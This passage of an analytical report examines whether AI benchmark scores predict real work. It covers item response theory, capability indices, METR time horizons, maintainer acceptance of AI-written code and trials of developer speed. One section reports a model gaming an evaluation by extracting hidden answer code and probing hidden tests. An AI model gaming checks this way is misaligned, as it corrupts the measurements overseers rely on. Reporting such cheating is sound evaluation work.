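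The practical value of the rise to 62.7% is harder to judge. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on an internal successor to GDPval. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments with several steps, it scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost. ARC-AGI-3 could not have predicted either gain, because GPT-6 had already scored 99.95% on it.

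Models that score near the maximum on one test can still differ widely in ability, as a test with a simulated robot shows. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Liz Laurente-Ticong, reports results that Artificial Analysis released in November 2026 for nine models, which wrote code to control a humanoid robot in ten household and industrial jobs. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, GPT-6 Astra 46.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol 33.1, although ARC Prize lists all three at 96% or more on ARC-AGI-3. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. Part of the difficulty was grasping objects, which the ARC-AGI-3 games don't involve.

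Users' complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra concern an ability closer to the one the games are meant to test. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that most of the feedback has been negative. Comments gathered by one writer don't show how often the model fails, but it comes from the release that scored 100% on games where the player has to discover the goal unaided. In those games, a player who guesses correctly finds out by moving on to the next level, whereas someone who asks for a report may not find out that the model misunderstood the request until they read it.

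## Predicting success on new tasks from test scores

GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 gave little idea of how well it would control a robot or respond to a vague request. Educational testers, who have long faced a similar problem with exams, combine many questions and estimate how the test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together affect the result. AI researchers have borrowed these methods to predict how a model will do on tasks it has not attempted.

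### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The standard method, item response theory, gives the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly as

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and b is the question's difficulty on the same scale. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The expression exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success.

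Suppose a model has an ability of 1. On an easy question with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, its chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. On a hard question with difficulty 2 and discrimination 2, it is 1 ÷ (1 + e²), or 12%. A better model with an ability of 1.5 would have chances of 82% and 27%, so the hard question separates the two models better.

Researchers estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty and discrimination by giving many models the same questions and finding the values that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. They can then predict how a model will do on a question it has never tried. The usual version of the method only works if other models have tried the question, because otherwise there is no estimate of its difficulty.

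Most AI benchmarks report a plain average instead, which gives every question the same weight. Jo and Wilson point out that two models with the same average can have different abilities under item response theory. Suppose model A gets only the hard question above right, and model B only the easy one. Both score 50%, but A gets the higher ability estimate because the hard question discriminates better.

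The formula assumes that mistakes on different questions are independent once ability is accounted for. Jo and Wilson object to plain averages because phrasing and settings shift many answers together, and that objection applies here too. Like any single total, an ability score also needs evidence that the questions measure something in common.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI applies almost the same formula to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which Epoch also uses, with a different numerical scale, for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

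score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

Ho and colleagues applied this method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Despite the missing scores, the method can compare models that have not taken the same test. If models A and B have taken one test, and B and C have taken another, A and C can be compared through B. The method can therefore compare models from different years, even though developers stop using old benchmarks once they become too easy.

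The researchers set the zero point of the scale at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, and fixed the test's slope at 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula gives them expected scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, their expected scores are 6% and 61%. The difference in capability is the same, but WinoGrande is too easy to show it clearly.

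Ho and colleagues tested the formula by repeatedly hiding a tenth of the data and predicting it from the rest. The formula explained about 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of around 10 percentage points. Capability estimates also predicted models' time horizons on software tasks better than most single benchmarks did. They explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data to compare.

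Predictions that are off by 10 points can still separate a weak model from a strong one, but they can't reliably rank two leading models. The errors also follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google more on images. A buyer who needs a model for code or images should therefore look at the relevant benchmarks as well as the overall index.

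The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, although the questions would be the same. The method can't predict scores on a new benchmark until some models have taken it. If nearly all of them do badly, the estimate of the benchmark's difficulty is very uncertain and probably too high.

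### Rating what each question demands

One way to predict a system's results on untested questions is to read them and estimate their difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to finish it. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more, with worked examples at every level.

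For example, in one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble without Sally knowing, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers. A logic puzzle about which As are Bs might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with a consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions and built an ability profile for each:

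1. They took one scale, such as knowledge of natural science, and grouped the questions by their level on it.
2. They dropped any question that rated higher on another scale, so that the chosen demand was at least as high as every other.
3. They plotted the model's success rate at each level and fitted a falling curve.
4. They recorded roughly the level at which the model would succeed half the time.

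Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, got 62% of the natural science questions right and has an ability of 4.3 in that area. If the researchers had included 500 copies of each level-5 question, its score would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not have changed. Adversarial filtering lowers averages in the same way. A model's abilities are also calculated from its own results alone, whereas estimates from item response theory can change when researchers add other models.

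Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to estimate the model's chance of success on a question from the question's 18 ratings and how hard the answer was to guess. They compared these programs with a version of Llama that they had trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a simpler program that used a numerical summary of the words.

The table shows how often each method would give a higher predicted chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.50, and so would predicting the model's average score for every question. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

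| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings predicted success no better than the trained Llama, though they took seconds of computing per model instead of 300 hours. Their advantage was on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the word summary did no better than guessing. This suggests that the ratings describe something about difficulty that carries over between benchmarks. Their predicted probabilities on the unfamiliar benchmarks also differed from actual success rates by only about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for Llama.

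The predictions were less accurate for the strongest models, which are the ones people would most want to know about. For GPT-4o, the figure fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on unfamiliar benchmarks, but for o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because their collection had too few very hard questions, so the best models seldom failed. Today's models are stronger than o1 and would need harder questions and longer scales. The method also covers only text questions with answers that a program can mark, so predicting results on an unfamiliar benchmark doesn't show that it can predict success at an unfamiliar job.

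The ratings showed that a collection of Chinese civil service exam questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also required considerable skill in most other abilities. A model's success on questions labelled "reasoning" may therefore depend on other abilities. Three benchmarks for reasoning about time had such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one.

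### Whether tests with the same label agree

Psychologists check whether a test is labeled correctly by comparing its results with those of other tests. Convergent validity is the degree to which tests of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity is the degree to which tests of different things don't. For example, two bathroom scales should rank a group of people in the same order, and neither ranking should match one from a thermometer as closely.

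Desai, Truong and colleagues applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026). They gave benchmarks with similar aims the same label, such as "knowledge" or "bias", and measured how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. They excluded four benchmarks that no longer separated the models and four whose results depended too much on answer format, leaving 48.

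Benchmarks labelled as testing the same capability agreed with each other, but they often agreed just as closely with benchmarks labelled as testing a different one. Summarisation was the only exception. Desai and colleagues also checked individual answers, using a simple version of item response theory. They measured how much the predictions for two benchmarks improved when each model had a separate ability score for each benchmark instead of one score for both. On the same scale as the table above, the improvement was 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. These results give no evidence that "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measure different abilities.

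By contrast, safety benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content often ranked models differently from other benchmarks with the same label, and some pairs tended to rank them in reverse order. A model's rank on one bias benchmark is therefore poor evidence of its rank on another. "Bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made.

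Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' ranks on BBQ accuracy matched their ranks on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their ranks on other bias benchmarks. Companies often publish BBQ accuracy as their only bias result for a new model.

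The scoring method also affected which benchmarks agreed. A benchmark's racial bias results were closer to its own gender bias results than to another benchmark's racial bias results. Free-text benchmarks graded by a language model tended to agree with one another, whatever they were supposed to measure. Agreement between two such benchmarks may therefore be an effect of the grader.

The labels for refusing harmful requests and for over-refusal worked as intended. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless ones. Researchers had created the over-refusal benchmarks because a model can look safe by refusing too much. Using separate scores for the two benchmarks improved predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pair of labels.

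### Fodor's case against benchmarks

In *Line Goes Up?*, James Fodor (2025) argues that benchmark scores are highly unsuitable for measuring competence that carries over to other tasks. Developers design and train models to do well on well-known benchmarks, and a measure becomes less useful when people aim for it directly. Similarly, practice raises people's IQ scores but makes those scores worse predictors of performance on other tasks. Fodor adds that few benchmark makers offer evidence that high scores correlate with success at useful work. In one interview study, most of the 19 policy analysts, academics and industry professionals doubted that such a correlation exists.

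Fodor also cites experiments in which small changes to questions had large effects. Rewording questions changed between 20% and 40% of ChatGPT's answers, and reordering multiple-choice options changed accuracy by up to 25 percentage points. GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the public physics questions in one benchmark, but only 26% of new ones generated by a program. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, models did about as well on the hardest questions as on the easier ones, whereas experts' advantage over non-experts was twice as large on the hardest questions. He suspects that models answer these questions differently from people, perhaps by using superficial rules of thumb.

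These experiments used models that companies have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how fragile current ones are. The statistical results also count against the strongest version of his claim. Zhou and colleagues predicted results on one benchmark from results on others with some success, which would be impossible if success on each benchmark came only from tricks specific to it. On most of their scales, models also failed more often on questions with higher ratings, so what makes a question demanding for people is at least partly related to what makes it hard for models.

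But these studies predict results on constructed tasks from results on other constructed tasks, so they don't answer Fodor's point about useful work. Even if the predictions were perfect, only a comparison with results from real work could show whether the same models succeed when nobody has written the question for them.

### Practice and common causes

As with ARC's private puzzles, a model can practise a type of question without seeing the test itself. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt raised this problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. If a newer model has had more practice with multiple-choice questions than an older one, part of its lead may come from familiarity with the format. Fodor cites an estimate that such familiarity raised GPT-3 models' scores on older benchmarks by about 20 percentage points relative to newer benchmarks.

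Ho and colleagues looked for a related effect, the tendency of developers to concentrate on the benchmarks they advertise. They split benchmarks from 2024 or later into those on which a leading developer had published a score and those on which none had. Capability estimates from the advertised group were 0.12 units higher, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the rate they measured. On average, about 22% of random splits produced a gap at least as large, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

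This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison involved only about ten benchmarks in each group and could have missed a moderate effect. It also can't detect practice that raises scores on both groups, such as general training on exam-style questions. Giving every model the same practice before the test would be a better check on that.

Another objection is that scores on different tests may rise together because of a general factor that affects them all. Children with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older. Shoe size could therefore predict vocabulary fairly well among children aged four to twelve, but it would fail in a class of ten-year-olds. Similarly, one model may beat another at both law questions and algebra simply because its developer used more computing power and data. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of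 the computing power used in training. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of such a general factor, which may partly explain why their capability benchmarks were so hard to tell apart.

Test scores can predict a new model's success on other tasks if it was trained in much the same way as earlier models. The predictions become unreliable when a developer changes the training method. Zhou and colleagues found that models' knowledge depended mostly on their size, whereas training in step-by-step reasoning improved logic and mathematics even in fairly small models. A small reasoning model can therefore be strong in logic and weak in knowledge, and a single capability score would hide this. The 2003 program written to pass IQ tests was a more extreme case, because it had no abilities beyond the test questions.

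### Rankings and success rates

A prediction that one model will beat another needs much less information than a prediction of how often either will succeed. The two example models from the start of this section, with abilities of 1 and 1.5, would get these scores on different mixes of the easy and hard questions:

| Mix of questions | Ability 1 | Ability 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 61% | 71% |
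| 20% easy, 80% hard | 24% | 38% |

The better model comes first on both mixes of easy and hard questions, but its success rate nearly halves when most of the questions are hard. If a single ability decides the answers, the model with more of it has a better chance on every question, so apart from luck it should lead on any mix.

Image recognition shows the same pattern. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compared models' scores on ImageNet with their scores on newly collected test images. On one version of the new test, the top 13 models lost between half a percentage point and one percentage point of accuracy, and none moved more than one place in the ranking.

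That test used the same categories as the original. Salaudeen and Hardt created ImageNot, a collection deliberately different from ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how they took six learning algorithms that had each raised scores on ImageNet and trained them from scratch on ImageNot. The gains from one algorithm to the next were similar to those on ImageNet. Absolute scores did not carry over in the same way, and the paper reports large drops in accuracy alongside stable rankings in studies of this kind.

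The result applies to the training methods, because Salaudeen and Hardt used each one to train a model on new pictures. Someone who buys a finished model usually can't retrain it this way. The result is still good evidence that years of competition on one artificial benchmark led researchers to methods that were better in general, not just on ImageNet.

Rankings are less stable when models have different strengths, as Claude and Gemini did on code and images, or when their scores are very close. Desai and colleagues found no stable ranking for some safety labels. A stable ranking can help a company choose a model, but the company also needs to know the success rate to judge whether the best model is good enough to work unsupervised.

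That rate depends on the mix of tasks, as it did with the film reviews. Zhou and colleagues could predict it because they had rated every question in the unfamiliar benchmarks. A company could instead use public rankings to choose a few models and try them on a random sample of its own work. If a model succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so its true success rate on that work is probably between about 72% and 88%. This works only if the company can tell which attempts succeeded.

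## Software: tests passed, code accepted, time saved

Researchers have compared constructed tasks with real work more closely in software than in any other field, because programmers can often check an attempt by running it. A programming benchmark usually counts an attempt as a success if the code passes a set of automatic tests. A company that pays for software also wants to know whether its engineers would accept the code into their product, and whether they finish sooner with the AI system. Code can pass its tests but be too badly written to accept, and it can save an engineer time even if it needs repairs.

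### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known chart of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure because they thought the practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR proceeds as follows:

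1. Skilled professionals do the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no such times, it estimates them.
2. The model attempts each task, and METR records whether it succeeded.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR's paper summary, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports that the time people needed for a task strongly predicted whether models would succeed at it. Models from early 2025 completed nearly all tasks that took people under four minutes, but fewer than a tenth of those that took more than about four hours.

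The curve resembles the one in item response theory, with task length in place of difficulty. If t is the human time, the formula that METR (2026) gives for the horizon is equivalent to

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both numbers separately for each model. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in this calculation, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

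Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, shows how shallow the curve can be. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply that β is about 0.58, which gives these chances of success:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
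| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Opus 4.5, with a horizon of nearly five hours, would therefore fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks. Errors that accumulate at a constant rate, as in the simplest account of the Tower of Hanoi results, can't explain this, because the model would then succeed on 80% of tasks about 93 minutes long. It must have failed some fairly short tasks for reasons that had little to do with their length.

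### What a five-hour horizon does not mean

In January 2026 one of the paper's main authors listed common misreadings of time horizons in a note published by METR (2026). A five-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for five hours, since models usually finish much faster than people, or that a company can hand over any job that takes a person less than five hours. Some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 that far gives a horizon of 22 seconds, but the real figure is unknown because METR has too few tasks to measure such high reliability. By the note's estimate, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken.

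The estimates are also imprecise. METR gets its error bars by repeating the calculation on random resamples of the tasks and attempts. For Opus 4.5, the error bars ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The note's author says he doesn't know whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Horizons vary greatly between kinds of work. When METR measured them in other fields, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour software horizon could only manage screen tasks that take a human three to eight minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes, according to the note. Even within software, length doesn't always predict success. On SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of paid freelance jobs, a job's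 price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and the author still doesn't know why.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 features each had, such as a changing environment, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average was about 3 and no task scored above 8, whereas they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models did worse on messy tasks than their length predicted, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. That supports using the chart to follow progress, but METR had no tasks with ten or twelve of these features, so the chart doesn't show how long a horizon would be on such work.

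Another reason for caution is that the people METR timed, though skilled, started each task without knowing the code, as a new contractor would. Someone who works on a program every day may need a fraction of the time, so a "four-hour" task on METR's scale could take one hour for the person who would otherwise do it.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes this lack of realism its first objection to the chart. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original collection fell in the range that decided the leading models' horizons. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, kinds of task that developers deliberately train their models on. One or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the error bars for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially,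 although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously better.

These critics are right about the figures for individual models. The long-run trend is more reliable, because horizons have grown from seconds to hours since 2019, and a twofold error in any one of them hardly changes the slope. But all the critics' points about the choice of tasks also apply to the trend, which describes progress on self-contained technical work that a program can check and that developers can train models on directly.

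### Running out of long tasks

METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those (METR, 2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this version as "nearly saturated". Since May, METR has warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model solves almost everything in the collection, its success curve stays above 50% across the range of task lengths, and METR has to extrapolate to lengths it hasn't tested.

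With so few long tasks, the treatment of a handful of attempts can decide the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

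| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The 270-hour figure includes credit for work the model didn't do. The 11.3-hour figure may be too low, since a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly. Harding and Sharadin's account of capability supports excluding the cheating attempts, because an attempt to get round a task is little evidence of whether the model could have done it. But excluding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

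*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new collection that METR published on 20 November 2026, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 had been about seven months.

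The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are a small sample, but METR would have been unlikely to notice this weakness using only automatically scored tasks.

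### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish how often their own staff get what they wanted from coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs by themselves. The Russian site iXBT reported OpenAI's November figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to the two latest rates gives a 50% success rate for tasks of a little over two hours.

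Success rates varied widely around the averages, depending on the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring the training of a model and 72% when answering technical questions. They succeeded in only 29% when building environments for training and testing models, and 25% when writing code for the systems that run models for users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data to challenge METR's chart. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that use the Epoch Capabilities Index to extend METR's results to the newest models are 33 and 41 times longer. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

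Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. Naam notes that an expert may do one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses, and OpenAI's researchers are experts in their own code. That would still leave a factor of three or four, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain. His claim about the trend is weaker, because OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. If they hand over harder work each month, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability, and could even fall.

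### Whether anyone would accept the code

The mismatch had already shown up on a smaller scale in 2025, when METR checked whether projects could use AI-written code that passed their tests. For its *Research Update*, published that August, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a set of 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Each task had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The model worked alone and did not see the tests the developers had written.

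The AI system's code passed the tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read one attempt on each of 15 tasks and judged that the project could not add any of them to its official code without substantial further work. Four had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not do its main job properly.

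Many of these faults are easy to fix. METR did little to get the model's best work, and a prompt that spelled out each project's rules might have prevented some of the faults. Both projects also have stricter standards than much commercial software. The reviewers were METR's own staff, so the study couldn't show what a project's maintainers would have decided.

In a second study, published in March 2026, METR put that question to four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. All three projects supply problems to SWE-bench Verified, and the study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written contributions from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

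For the main analysis, the reviewers saw only contributions that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. The reviewers decided, as in their normal work, whether to accept each contribution or request changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection. METR did not tell them which contributions came from AI. It also told them to ignore whether a contribution included its own tests, which excluded one of the most common faults found in contributions in the earlier study.

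Reviewers disagree about code, so METR needed to know how often they would turn down good work. It mixed in 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR treated this as the highest rate to expect and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. For example, if maintainers accept 24% of a model's contributions and 60% pass the tests, the adjusted acceptance rate is 24 ÷ 68, or 35%, and the gap between passing and acceptance is 25 points instead of 36.

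Across the five models, adjusted acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the contributions that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

The maintainers rejected some contributions for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others because the code broke something elsewhere in the project or did not solve the reported problem, so even code that passed the tests did not always work. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing code did not solve the reported problem. They accepted Claude Opus 4's code only slightly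 more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, though more of its failures were only in code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models in that respect.

METR also calculated time horizons from the same contributions, first with the tests as the judge and then with the maintainers:

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
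| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These figures are rough, because the benchmark's problems cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extend the curves beyond them. Still, the choice of judge changes the horizon of the four newer models by a factor of five or more. For example, the same code can give a horizon of 50 minutes under one judge and 8 minutes under another.

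The agents had no chance to revise their code, which is the most important caveat. Human contributors usually get comments from a maintainer and try again, and the 47 human solutions were the final versions. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code, and it thinks better prompts could fix many of the faults. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, the study doesn't settle whether the models have this ability. It does show that a SWE-bench score is badly misleading if read as the share of problems an agent can solve by itself.

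Some smaller doubts could move the results in either direction. The 68% comes from only 47 contributions, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error bars leave out. The maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human solutions. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject whatever the tests rejected. It found an exception in only one of the 27 problems it checked, but OpenAI's audit found tests that reject correct solutions, so there may be more. METR found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this is weak, and the difference shrinks and is no longer significant when the analysis includes only models that were the best when released.

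### Whether developers finish sooner

Code that no maintainer would accept can still be a useful draft. METR's researchers estimated that the 15 attempts they read in 2025 needed an average of 42 minutes of repair, and the four that passed their tests needed 26. The original developers had taken about 78 minutes per task. An average attempt would therefore save time only if the developer spent less than about 36 minutes writing the prompt, waiting, and reading unfamiliar code. The repair times are rough guesses by people who didn't write the code.

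METR had measured the effect on time directly in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the same people worked under both conditions, differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

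The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after the trial they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The slowdown surprised METR too, since the best agents of the time could solve roughly half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. It is less surprising in light of the merge studies, because developers with high standards have to read and repair even code that passes its tests, and those who know a project well may write the code themselves almost as fast.

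The trial provides little evidence about beginners, small new projects or unfamiliar code, where a person's knowledge gives them less of an advantage over the AI. It also tested tools that are now well over a year old. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 to see how the effect had changed, and explained in February 2026 why it could no longer trust the new trial's design.

Developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks where AI helps, the saving on the remaining six is about 8%. Random assignment can't correct this, because developers held the tasks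 back before any were assigned.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered. Some developers now ran several agents at once, so nobody could tell how much of their time went to each task.

The results suggested that AI saved time. Developers who had been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both intervals included zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. METR thinks that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates of the time saved are more likely too low than too high. The old result therefore doesn't show how today's tools affect developers' speed, but nobody has produced a newer estimate of the same quality.

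Developers' estimates of their own speed are a poor substitute, since the first trial's participants were wrong even about whether AI had helped or hurt. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that they worked at up to 12 times their normal speed with the latest model. METR, which spent eleven weeks examining the company's data, called those answers very weak evidence. The answers took little effort to give, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

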